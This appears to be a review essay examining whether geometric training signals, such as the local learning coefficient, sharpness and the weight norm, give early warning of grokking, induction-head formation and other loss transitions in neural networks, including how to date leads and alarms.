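# Do weight-space geometry signals anticipate loss drops and new behaviour during neural network training?

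## Transitions in training and the signals said to precede them

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Each adjustment, or step, moves the weights in a direction that should lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network's predictions fit the data. The loss declines smoothly for most of a training run, but occasionally there is a transition, a short span of steps in which the loss drops sharply or an ability appears with hardly any change in the overall loss. Several research groups have looked for quantities, computed from the weights or the path of training, that change before a transition and so might give a warning that the loss curve does not.

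Grokking, which is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, shows why an early warning would be useful. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and held out the rest for testing. By epoch 1,400 the network had memorised the training sums. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and in this run also one step.) For the next 8,000 epochs, the training loss and the held-out loss both stayed flat. Then, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the held-out loss fell abruptly and accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. During the flat period, the training loss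 looked much the same as it would in a run that never generalises.

The network was changing during the plateau. Nanda and colleagues analysed the finished network and found that it adds numbers by turning them into rotations of a circle at five frequencies. They then went back to the checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, and deleted those five frequencies from the outputs. The deletion hurt performance on the training sums more and more as the plateau went on, so the network was coming to depend on the general method well before its held-out accuracy improved. But this measurement requires knowing the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. The open question is whether a general property of the weights, measurable without that knowledge, would have revealed the change.

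### Three settings where the date is known

To test whether a signal precedes a transition, a researcher has to date the transition without using that signal. Most of the evidence comes from three settings where this is possible.

Grokking on modular arithmetic is the oldest of these transitions. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme case in which a network learning division modulo 97 fitted the training half of the table in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Researchers date the transition by the rise in held-out accuracy, and they can change when it happens. On a related task (combining permutations of five objects), with a quarter to a third of the table in training, removing one per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, which shrinks every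 weight slightly towards zero at each step, also affects the timing. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker decay delays grokking, and that their networks never grokked without decay or some other form of regularisation. Weight decay is not always necessary, since the million-step run of Power and colleagues used none. Still, where removing regularisation does prevent grokking, it gives researchers runs that memorise but never generalise, and a proposed warning signal should not appear in those runs.

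The formation of induction heads is an example closer to real language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its attention heads fetch information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models become much better at using long contexts. Their loss is lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, and this difference grows from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4. The overall loss curve also has a small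 bump in this window.

For induction heads, the independent date comes from a probe, a measurement aimed at one ability or structure. Olsson and colleagues fed the models repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head on whether it attended to the token that induction would predict. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses a different probe, a head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one, and the heads again emerge as the loss suddenly falls. Ordinary one-layer transformers provide a natural control, since they cannot build an induction head and show no bump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that one layer sufficed, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier.

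The timing of emergence is also fairly regular. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives, for a simplified transformer, that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and the ability emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. For their large models, however, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints, too few to detect a signal that moved slightly before the transition.

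The toy model of superposition is the most artificial case and the best understood. It is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with more features to store than hidden dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the version with six features and two hidden dimensions. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the solutions at which training stalls are mostly regular polygons, with arrows pointing to the corners and any left-over arrows unused. The paper lists 18 families of these solutions and their losses, such as 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon. A researcher can therefore use the loss at a plateau to identify the solution, and check it by plotting the arrows.

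The drop from one plateau to the next is the transition, and no other setting shows so exactly what the network changed from and to. However, Chen and colleagues partly staged the drops in their main experiment by starting training close to a high-loss, four-cornered solution, so that several would follow in quick succession. They also never saw ordinary training move from pentagon to hexagon, although their theory predicts this transition for a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, and their sampling confirms it.

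### Four quantities to watch

Three of the four proposed signals are easiest to picture on a landscape, where the weights are the coordinates of a position and the loss is the height of the ground there. With two weights this is ordinary terrain, but a real network's landscape has a horizontal dimension for every weight. Training moves downhill, guided only by the local slope, which is the gradient.

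The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly the region of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss limit is lowered towards the minimum. The volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum scales roughly as ε raised to the power λ (up to a logarithmic factor), where λ is the LLC. If the loss forms a round bowl over two weights, λ is 1, and halving ε halves the area of the region. If it forms a straight trough with a level floor, λ is 1/2, and halving ε reduces the area by only about 29 per cent. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution, one with more ways to change the weights without changing the loss.

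The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose weights can change without changing the output. In the toy model, a hexagon fixes one more arrow (two weights) and one more bias than a pentagon. This removes three free parameters, and the LLC rises by 1.5, from 7 to 8.5. Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly in larger networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a checkpoint.

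Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It measures curvature along the most strongly curved direction, so a ravine with steep walls has high sharpness even if its floor is level. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that sharpness differs from the LLC because the largest eigenvalue ignores the flat directions. Even the full Hessian can't always distinguish losses with different LLCs. With a single weight w, a loss of w⁴ and a loss that is zero everywhere both have zero curvature at the origin, yet their LLCs are 1/4 and 0.

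The commutator defect is related to sharpness but takes less compute to measure. To measure it, one takes a gradient step on one batch of data and then on a second, returns to the starting weights, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the step lengths. Where the loss slopes evenly, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

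The weight norm is the distance from the network's position to the origin, where every weight is zero. Weight decay pulls the network towards that point. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted losses against the norm and found that the training loss typically resembles an "L" and the held-out loss a "U". Above a certain norm, the training loss is low over a wide range, whereas the held-out loss is low only around the bottom of the U. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit its training data straight away and then drift inwards until it reaches the region where it generalises. On this account, the norm should fall during the plateau, before the held-out loss drops. In the modular-addition run, the sum of squared weights did fall smoothly through the plateau, and it fell more steeply once the held-out loss began to drop.

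Turns in the output trajectory are changes in what the network predicts, and they reflect its weights only indirectly. To trace this trajectory, researchers record the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint is then a point in a high-dimensional space, and the sequence of points forms a path. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most, called principal components, and plotting the first two gives a two-dimensional view of the path. Olsson and colleagues did this with the losses on 10,000 individual tokens. They found that the paths of models with two or more layers bend sharply during the period when induction heads form, while the path of the one-layer model has no such bend.

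### The hope, and three claims it runs together

Abrupt change worries people who work on AI safety because observers can extrapolate while a network changes slowly, but extrapolation fails at a transition. Olsson and colleagues warn that undesired or dangerous behaviour could emerge as suddenly as induction heads do.

The idea that geometry might help detect transitions early developed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), a post that proposed studying networks through the phase transitions they undergo in training. A reader asked in the comments whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it would later grok. One co-author replied that "training and test performance are lagging indicators of phase transitions". He added that, in the group's limited experience, measures such as the local learning coefficient (LLC)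 seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way, as in the toy model of superposition. He did not know whether this was early enough to detect a structure as it began to form.

The remark is cautious, and its author uses "transition" in a slightly different sense, to mean a change inside the network that shows up late in performance. Most experiments date the transition by the loss or by a probe. With that dating, the remark becomes a testable prediction that the LLC signal should precede the transition, so the date of the transition minus the date of the signal should be positive. A negative difference means the signal lags.

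A good part of the later literature that seems to support the prediction supports only the weaker claim that the signal changes at the transition. Chen and colleagues report that each drop in the toy model's loss is accompanied by a jump in the estimated LLC. Olsson and colleagues place the bend in the output trajectory in the same window as the other changes they report. Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the LLC through the training of a language model with about three million parameters, write that changes in degeneracy "coincide" with changes in structure and behaviour. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, which they located by smoothing the curve of the completed run. Even a stage boundary that falls before a change in behaviour was therefore identified only in hindsight. A signal that coincides with a transition gives no advance warning of it, but researchers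 can use it to find the steps worth examining when they don't know which ability to probe for.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, claims that the commutator defect rises before grokking. One of its tasks is SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked, and the defect rose first in 11 of those. (The paper's list of contributions gives this as 11 of 11, which omits the grokking run without a usable lead.) Even 12 of 12 would not show how often the defect rises in runs that never grok, because the count includes only runs that did.

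The five-frequency measurement of Nanda and colleagues changes thousands of epochs before the held-out loss does, but nobody could have made it at that point in training because it required knowledge that was not yet available. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this is typical of such progress measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general notion of criticality for predicting when a transition would happen.

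Testing whether a signal can forecast a transition, and not just precede it, requires an alarm rule that is fixed beforehand and uses only past checkpoints. It also requires runs without a transition to try the rule on. The detection rate is the share of runs with a transition in which the alarm fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without one in which it fires. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both rates for an alarm based on a spectral statistic. The alarm fired in four of the five runs that grokked (80 per cent), with a median lead of 1,068 steps, and in six of the 12 that did not (50 per cent). The signal therefore preceded grokking in most of the runs that grokked, but six of the ten alarms were false.

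How early a signal fires matters as much as how many alarms it raises. In Howe's 30 runs, a training-loss threshold, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, put the runs in almost exactly the order in which induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A probe for previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit, had the same correlation. The probe fired a median of 975 steps ahead, while the loss threshold fired a median of 50 steps ahead, when the drop had in effect begun. The probe requires knowing the mechanism of induction in advance, whereas the LLC, sharpness, the weight norm and the output trajectory are supposed to work without that knowledge. If one of them predicted the order of the runs equally well but also fired 50 steps ahead, it would add nothing to what the loss curve already shows.

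## How to date a signal and a transition

A lead is the difference between two dates, and the researcher chooses a rule for finding each one. Howe's median lead of 975 steps, for instance, runs from the evaluation at which a previous-token head first scores 0.10 to the point where the model's advantage on repeated text reaches 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. Different thresholds would give different leads on the same 30 runs.

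### From the event to the lead

The first step is to identify the event, either a drop in the loss or a jump on a named probe. These can happen at different times, even within what looks like one transition. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words, and found two breaks within one steep drop in the loss. First, attention heads abruptly specialised in the grammatical relations between words. Then the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A signal that moved between these breaks would come after the change in attention but before the change in grammatical judgement.

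The next choice is which point on the event's curve to date. This can be the onset, midpoint or completion, meaning the step at which the curve has covered a stated small fraction, half, or a stated large fraction of its total change. For grokking, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the step at which held-out accuracy first exceeds zero from the step at which it first reaches 100 per cent. Any signal has a longer lead when measured against the later step. Papers also use the same word for different points. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* defines the "onset" of grokking as the first step at which held-out accuracy passes 99 per cent, when the rise is almost complete.

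The researcher then fixes the alarm rule, which states the quantity to watch, its threshold, and how many evaluations in a row must cross it. The researcher must do this before anyone looks at the test runs, because someone who has seen the curves can often find a threshold that makes the signal come first. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tried out thresholds on a single seed, then kept them for every experiment. Howe allows one alarm per run. An alarm after the event earns no credit, and a run that transitions without an alarm counts as a miss.

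The lead itself is a subtraction:

lead = transition step − signal step

lead fraction = lead ÷ transition step

If the signal fires at step 800 and the transition comes at step 1,000, the lead is 200 steps and the lead fraction is 20 per cent. A signal that fires after the transition has a negative lead, which should still be included in the average. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* reports a median lead of 1,068 steps, but that figure leaves out the one grokking run in which the alarm came after the transition. Including that run lowers the median to 574 steps.

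The lead in steps shows how much time a researcher has to act, while the lead as a fraction of the steps up to the event allows fast and slow runs to be compared. In Howe's experiments, halving the learning rate (the size of each training step) made the lead 2.27 times as long, so a forecast of "975 steps after the alarm" would have failed. The fraction varied much less. Across 80 runs with varied settings, the alarm came at a median of 84 per cent of the way to the event, a lead fraction of about 16 per cent.

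However, a signal can have a large lead fraction and still carry no information about the run. A signal that fires at step 1,000 of every run has a lead fraction of 50 per cent if the transition comes at step 2,000, and 99 per cent if it comes at step 100,000.

### Rules for dating a curve

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. It suits accuracy, which has a known floor and ceiling, and grokking papers commonly use 95, 98 or 99 per cent. When the ceiling is unknown, the threshold can be a share of the run's own maximum, but this has a drawback for forecasting because the maximum isn't known until the run is over. Outliers can also shift the date. Howe first dated events at 50 per cent of each run's maximum, then switched to absolute criteria after a single outlier late in training shifted the date in one series of models.

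Many geometric signals have no natural scale, so researchers often set the threshold at a multiple of a baseline. Xu dates the commutator defect at the first step where it exceeds both ten times the median of its first three measurements and an absolute floor of 20. The floor keeps noise from triggering the rule when the baseline is close to zero. Multiples work badly for a quantity that starts high and changes little. For instance, the LLC's rise from 7 to 8.5 in the toy model would not meet even a twofold threshold.

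The baseline must also be measured before the transition. Golwala tracks the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), which compares the distance between classes with the spread within them, in the layer just before the output. Golwala flags a transition when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In most of the runs, grokking comes well after that step. But when Golwala trained on 40 per cent of the table, accuracy passed 95 per cent at step 3,000, and the flag came 500 steps later. With 50 per cent, the flag and the transition both came at step 3,100.

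Golwala attributes the missing lead to plentiful data, which would make the network's representations reorganise and its accuracy rise almost together. That may be true, but these two runs can't confirm it. With a baseline at step 3,000 and an evaluation every 100 steps, the earliest possible flag was at step 3,100, which was too late for a positive lead in either run.

A third rule picks the training step where the curve is steepest. It needs no threshold, and on a symmetrical curve it picks the midpoint. However, it is sensitive to noise, because a single erratic measurement can produce the steepest slope of the run.

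Change-point fits use more of the data. They split the series into segments, fit a simple model to each, such as a constant level, and place the cuts to minimize total error, usually with a penalty for each extra cut. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses such a fit to find the checkpoint where a model's scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences begin to separate.

Whatever the rule, accuracy may cross the threshold and then fall back below it. One of Xu's runs on Dyck, the task of tracking the depth of nested brackets, first crossed 98 per cent accuracy at step 900 but did not hold it for three consecutive evaluations until step 11,900. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports runs that fell back below 95 per cent long after grokking. It therefore classifies checkpoints by whether the run has ever crossed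 the threshold, because classifying them by current accuracy would have counted those late checkpoints as pre-transition.

Waiting to confirm a crossing shortens an alarm's lead time. If evaluations are 500 steps apart and the rule requires three consecutive evaluations past the threshold, the alarm comes 1,000 steps after the first crossing. A researcher may backdate the transition to its first crossing, but the alarm dates from the last of the required evaluations.

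### A lead between two identical curves

The choice of thresholds can create a lead where there is none. Suppose that a signal and the held-out accuracy both rise from 0 to 1 along exactly the same logistic curve, with its midpoint at step 5,000 and a scale of 200 steps:

share of the rise covered at step t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − 5,000)/200))

Solving for t gives the step at which the curve has covered a share p:

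t = 5,000 + 200 × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A researcher who wants an early signal might date it at 10 per cent. The logarithm of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 is −2.197, which dates the signal to step 4,561. The same researcher might count the task as learned at 98 per cent accuracy. The logarithm of 0.98 ÷ 0.02 is 3.892, which puts the transition at step 5,778. The signal now leads by about 1,218 steps, a lead fraction of 21 per cent, although the curves are identical.

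If the thresholds are swapped, so that the signal is dated at 98 per cent and accuracy at 10 per cent, the signal lags by the same 1,218 steps. If both are dated at 10 per cent, or both at 98, the difference is zero. To make the dates comparable, a researcher rescales each curve to run from 0 before the change to 1 after it, then dates both at the same fraction of the change.

Dating the signal by when it reaches a multiple of its baseline can exaggerate the lead further. A logistic curve grows exponentially far below its midpoint, so it reaches ten times its step 3,000 value by step 3,461, when it has completed less than 0.05 per cent of its rise. If the transition is dated at 98 per cent accuracy, the signal appears to lead by 2,318 steps, although the two curves are again identical. Noise would probably hide so small a change in a real run, but the calculation shows why a relative threshold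 needs a floor.

Using the same share for both curves can still mislead if one is more gradual. For example, the signal might keep its midpoint at step 5,000 but have a scale of 400 steps, twice that of accuracy.

| Share of the rise covered | Signal | Accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4,121 | 4,561 | 439 |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 90 per cent | 5,879 | 5,439 | −439 |

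The signal starts changing before the transition does, reaches its midpoint at the same step, and finishes later. Reporting only the onset or only the completion would therefore make the signal look early or late, respectively. Reporting all three points shows that the signal changes more slowly than the transition and is centred on the same step.

Golwala's results show how much the lead can depend on the accuracy used to date the transition. Over eight seeds, the ILDR flag went up a mean of 950 steps before accuracy reached 95 per cent, with lead fractions between 9 and 24 per cent. The artificial lead of 21 per cent falls within that range. This alone doesn't make Golwala's lead artificial, but in a separate experiment with five seeds, accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 35, 32, 37, 7 and 99 per cent. If the transition had been dated at 30 per cent accuracy, the lead would have been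 at most 200 steps in four of the five runs, compared with 800, 1,200, 700 and 200 steps at 95 per cent. The flag clearly went up well before most of the rise only in the run with 7 per cent accuracy.

### Hindsight dates and alarms

Even a correct date is useless as a warning if finding it requires data from after the transition. Suppose a signal jumps from 0 to 1 at step 5,000, and a researcher smooths it by averaging over the 1,000 steps on either side of each point. The smoothed curve reaches 10 per cent at step 4,200. If accuracy also jumps at step 5,000 but is not smoothed, the signal appears to lead by 800 steps. A monitor running during training could average only over past steps, so with a 2,000-step window its average would not reach 10 per cent until step 5,200.

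Fitting a curve to a whole run, as Hoogland and colleagues do to smooth the LLC, has the same effect, because later checkpoints influence the fitted values at earlier ones.

The dating rule in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* uses later checkpoints explicitly. For a measurement f and a chosen distance Δ, it picks the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps, so the rule finds the sharpest upward bend. For the logistic curve above, with Δ = 1,000, it gives step 4,418, when the curve has completed 5 per cent of its rise. But the formula needs the value at step 5,418, when the curve has completed 89 per cent. The rule suits its original purpose of establishing the order of two changes in completed runs, and the study applies it to both changes in the same way.

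Change-point fits also need data from after the change. *The Ignition Index* (2026) analyses 19 checkpoints of a model from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Its fit requires at least three checkpoints in every segment and dates a jump in the paper's index to step 256. The first three checkpoints of the new segment are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so the fit could not have produced this date before step 1,000, even if it had been repeated at every checkpoint.

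An alarm rule can use only past checkpoints. One long-established rule, CUSUM, adds up how far each new measurement exceeds its expected value, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested CUSUM and two similar rules on networks trained without labels, with limits set on separate control runs. The information of interest became harder to read from these networks during training, although their loss kept improving. Even the best pairings of signal and rule, picked after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. The event here was a loss of quality, not a new ability, but the result shows that a visible trend may not provide a usable alarm.

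No study can measure a lead shorter than the interval between its checkpoints, which is 1,000 steps for most of Pythia's training, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Researchers who train their own networks can avoid storing many checkpoints. *Response-Relevant Information* first records simple measurements every 100 steps without saving weights, then repeats each run exactly from its seed and saves the weights only at the steps of interest.

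### Whether a run will make the transition, and when

Notsawo and colleagues try to predict whether a run will ever make the transition, which is a different task from predicting when. They trained networks on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The pattern of oscillation across settings resembled that of held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps. Researchers could use this signal to stop runs that will not generalise, but it doesn't predict the step at which the others will. They estimate that step separately, from the fraction of the addition table used for training.

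The weight norm can separate grokking from non-grokking runs yet fail as a timed alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* scored 22 runs by the largest norm each reached, and this score separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one kind ranks above a randomly chosen run of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The paper then turned the norm into a timed alarm, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs. On new seeds, the alarm fired in none of the four grokking runs.

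The paper's own spectral statistic showed the opposite pattern from the norm. Its largest value separated the runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41, but as an alarm it fired before grokking in three of the four runs, with a median lead of 274 steps. Grokking went with stronger weight decay in these experiments, and weight decay directly shrinks the norm, so the norm may have separated the runs largely by reflecting a setting the researchers had chosen.

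Whether a run "never" generalises also depends on how long the researcher waits. The runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* end at step 6,000, but the paper mentions that some networks without weight decay generalise only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm counted as false at step 6,000 might therefore have proved right much later. Notsawo and colleagues give up on a run 1,000 steps after networks with the same share of training data typically generalise. Howe avoids the problem for induction by building runs that cannot acquire the ability, because either the training text contains no repetition or the network has only one layer.

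To test whether a signal predicts when a transition will happen, a researcher has to compare the dates of the two across runs that all make the transition, preferably with identical settings. Two of Xu's runs on SCAN differed only in their seed, and the commutator defect fired at step 1,500 in both. One grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The signal came first in both runs, with lead fractions of 62.5 and about 91 per cent, but no one could have told from its date which run would take four times as long to grok. Howe similarly found that the 30 language models improved slightly at copying repeated text before this ability jumped, but the timing of the early improvement had a rank correlation of only −0.03 with the timing of the jump.

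## What theory says about which quantity should move first

A network with two weights is simple enough to solve by hand, so we can calculate exactly when each signal in it changes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums of their inputs. A linear network with many layers can compute only what a single layer can, but its training error still shows long plateaus and sudden drops. With suitable starting weights, the training equations split into independent sets, each describing a pair of weights that learns one correlation between inputs and outputs.

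### Two weights, solved by hand

One such pair is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the right answer is to multiply by s, the loss is

L = (s − ab)² ÷ 2

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab), so two weights that start equal stay equal. Their product, p = ab, then follows

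dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

The product grows slowly while it is close to zero, fastest when it reaches half of s, and slowly again as it approaches s. To grow from a starting value p₀ to a value p, it needs a time of

t = (1 ÷ 2s) × ln[p(s − p₀) ÷ (p₀(s − p))]

Suppose s is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, so p starts at 0.0001. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps.

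The squared weight norm, a² + b² = 2p, doubles by t = 0.35. The loss has fallen by only 10 per cent at t = 3.15 and by half at t = 4.16. Measured to the midpoint of the loss drop, the norm's lead fraction is 92 per cent.

Sharpness, by contrast, falls before it rises. The Hessian of this loss has two eigenvalues, s − p and 3p − s, and sharpness is whichever is larger. At the start this is the first, at almost exactly 1. It shrinks as p grows, so sharpness falls to 0.5. The second then overtakes it, and sharpness climbs to a final value of 2. Sharpness passes its starting value only at t = 4.95, when p reaches 2/3 and 89 per cent of the loss drop is over.

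The early dip in sharpness does not precede the fall in loss either. As long as sharpness equals s − p, the loss is exactly half the square of the sharpness, so the two fall together. When sharpness has fallen by 10 per cent, at t = 3.51, the loss has already fallen by 19 per cent.

However, the Hessian trace, the sum of the two eigenvalues, is 2p, which equals the squared weight norm and doubles at t = 0.35. Whether curvature leads therefore depends on which standard summary of the Hessian is used. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, analysed a nearly identical model, a two-layer linear network trained on one example, and used the trace as a stand-in for sharpness. In larger networks, they found that sharpness and the weight norm are correlated until sharpness reaches a ceiling of about 2 divided by the learning rate. They also found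 no early reduction in sharpness in networks started from small weights, so the dip may be peculiar to the two-weight case.

### How much of the lead depends on the threshold

Doubling is an easy threshold to meet for a quantity that will eventually grow 10,000-fold, so the table instead shows when each curve has completed the same fractions of its total change. The rise in sharpness is measured from its lowest point, 0.5, to its final value.

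| Share of the change covered | Loss | Weight norm | Squared weight norm | Rise in sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.15 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.71 |
| 50 per cent | 4.16 | 4.07 | 4.61 | 5.15 |
| 90 per cent | 4.99 | 5.34 | 5.70 | 6.08 |

The rise in sharpness and the squared norm both lag behind the loss at the 10, 50 and 90 per cent points. The plain norm leads the loss at 10 per cent, is almost level with it at 50 and lags at 90. Squaring the norm therefore turns its lead at the onset into a lag, even though squaring adds no information.

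The loss curve also contains the early growth that makes the norm look like a warning. Multiplying out the formula for the loss, with s equal to 1, gives

L = 1/2 − p + p²/2

While p is small, the loss is therefore below 1/2 by almost exactly p. This drop doubles at t = 0.35, at the same time as the squared norm. On a linear scale the loss looks flat until about t = 3, but on a logarithmic scale the drop rises in a straight line from the first step.

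The norm may give a cleaner measurement than the loss. Between t = 0 and t = 0.35 the loss falls from 0.4999 to 0.4998, a change that random variation between batches would normally hide. Seeing it also requires knowing that the plateau lies at exactly 1/2. The norm has no sampling noise because it is computed directly from the weights. But in a larger network all the other weights contribute to it too. If their squared norm is 100, the first doubling of this pair's squared norm changes the total by two parts in a million.

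The time at which the squared norm doubles also does not predict when the loss will drop. If p starts at 0.000001 instead of 0.0001, the squared norm still doubles at t = 0.35, but the midpoint of the loss drop moves from 4.16 to 6.47. The drop can still be forecast by measuring both p and its growth rate. Early on, p grows at a rate of 2s, so these measurements give s, and the formula above then gives the time remaining.

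That calculation assumes that only one pair of weights is growing. Saxe and colleagues found that the time a pair takes to learn is inversely proportional to its s, so a network with several pairs learns the strongest correlation first. If a second pair has an s of 0.5 and the same starting weights, the midpoint of its loss drop comes at t = 7.64, after the first pair has almost finished learning. While the second pair learns, the network's squared norm rises only from about 2 to 3, so an alarm set to trigger when the norm doubles after the first drop would miss the second drop.

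### Escape from a saddle

The plateau in the two-weight model exists because training starts near a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but curves down in some directions and up in others. This saddle is at the origin, where both weights are zero. Saxe and colleagues note that the origin is an unstable fixed point. A network that starts exactly there never moves, but one that starts nearby moves away exponentially, at first too slowly to change the loss visibly. The plateau lasts as long as this growth takes.

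Larger networks may pass several saddles in a row. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes how a network that starts with very small weights stays near the origin until it escapes along some direction, and the loss then drops suddenly. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, it approaches another saddle at a lower loss and repeats the process. Researchers have proved this pattern for linear networks and for some two-layer networks on particular data. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), it is an open problem whether the pattern holds throughout the training of deeper networks.

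Near a saddle, there is reason to expect some signals to change before the loss, because the weights must move along the escape direction before the loss can fall. Which signals show this movement depends on the shape of the saddle. For example, adding a third weight to the model changes the loss to (s − abc)² ÷ 2. With s equal to 1 and all three weights starting at 0.01, the weight norm doubles at t = 50 and the loss falls by half at t = 98.7. If the weights start at 0.005, these times become 100 and 198.7. In both runs the norm doubles about halfway to the transition, so the doubling time helps predict when the loss will drop, which it did not do with two weights.

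Sharpness also goes from lagging the loss with two weights to leading it with three. With two weights, the saddle is strongly curved, so sharpness starts near 1 and has to fall before it can rise. With three, the loss surface has no curvature at the origin. Sharpness starts at 0.01 and grows in proportion to the weights, so it doubles when they do, at t = 50. Most of this lead again comes from the choice of threshold. Sharpness completes a tenth of its total rise at t = 96.9, just before the loss completes a tenth of its drop at t = 97.4.

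The initial weights also affect which way the trace moves first. In the model that Kalra and colleagues studied, some runs with larger initial weights first move towards the saddle, so the trace falls. Training slows near the saddle, and the trace rises once the network moves away. A rule based on a rise in the trace would treat these runs differently from runs that start close to the saddle, even though both end in the same kind of drop. Weight decay matters too, because it shrinks the norm during the plateau before grokking, whereas the norm in the two-weight model only grows.

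Some later events may leave no trace in the early training path. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports training a minimal network on 100 data points, once with clean labels and once with noisy ones. In both runs, the network followed almost the same early path, approaching a degenerate region, which produced a plateau, and then moving to a nearly optimal solution. The network learned the noise only late in training, which caused it to overfit, so a signal computed from the early path could hardly have shown which dataset the network was learning.

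### What the Bayesian account predicts

The theory behind the LLC describes a different kind of learner. A Bayesian learner does not hold one set of weights and adjust it. It assigns a probability to every possible set, and it updates this distribution, called the posterior, as data arrive. With n data points, the probability in the region around a solution depends on the region's free energy, which is roughly

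F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's loss per data point and λ is its LLC. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows faster than its logarithm, more data make fit count for more. A simple solution with a high loss can therefore dominate when data are scarce and give way to a complex solution with a low loss when they are plentiful.

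The pentagon and the hexagon in the toy model of superposition are two such solutions, with losses of 0.06874 and 0.04819 and LLCs of 7 and 8.5. Chen and colleagues add a constant to each free energy, 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, to account for the probability that the learner gave these weights before seeing any data. With 300 data points, the free energies are 64.2 for the pentagon and 69.3 for the hexagon, so the learner prefers the pentagon, which has the lower free energy. With 1,000 data points, they are 120.7 for the pentagon and 113.3 for the hexagon, so the learner prefers the hexagon.

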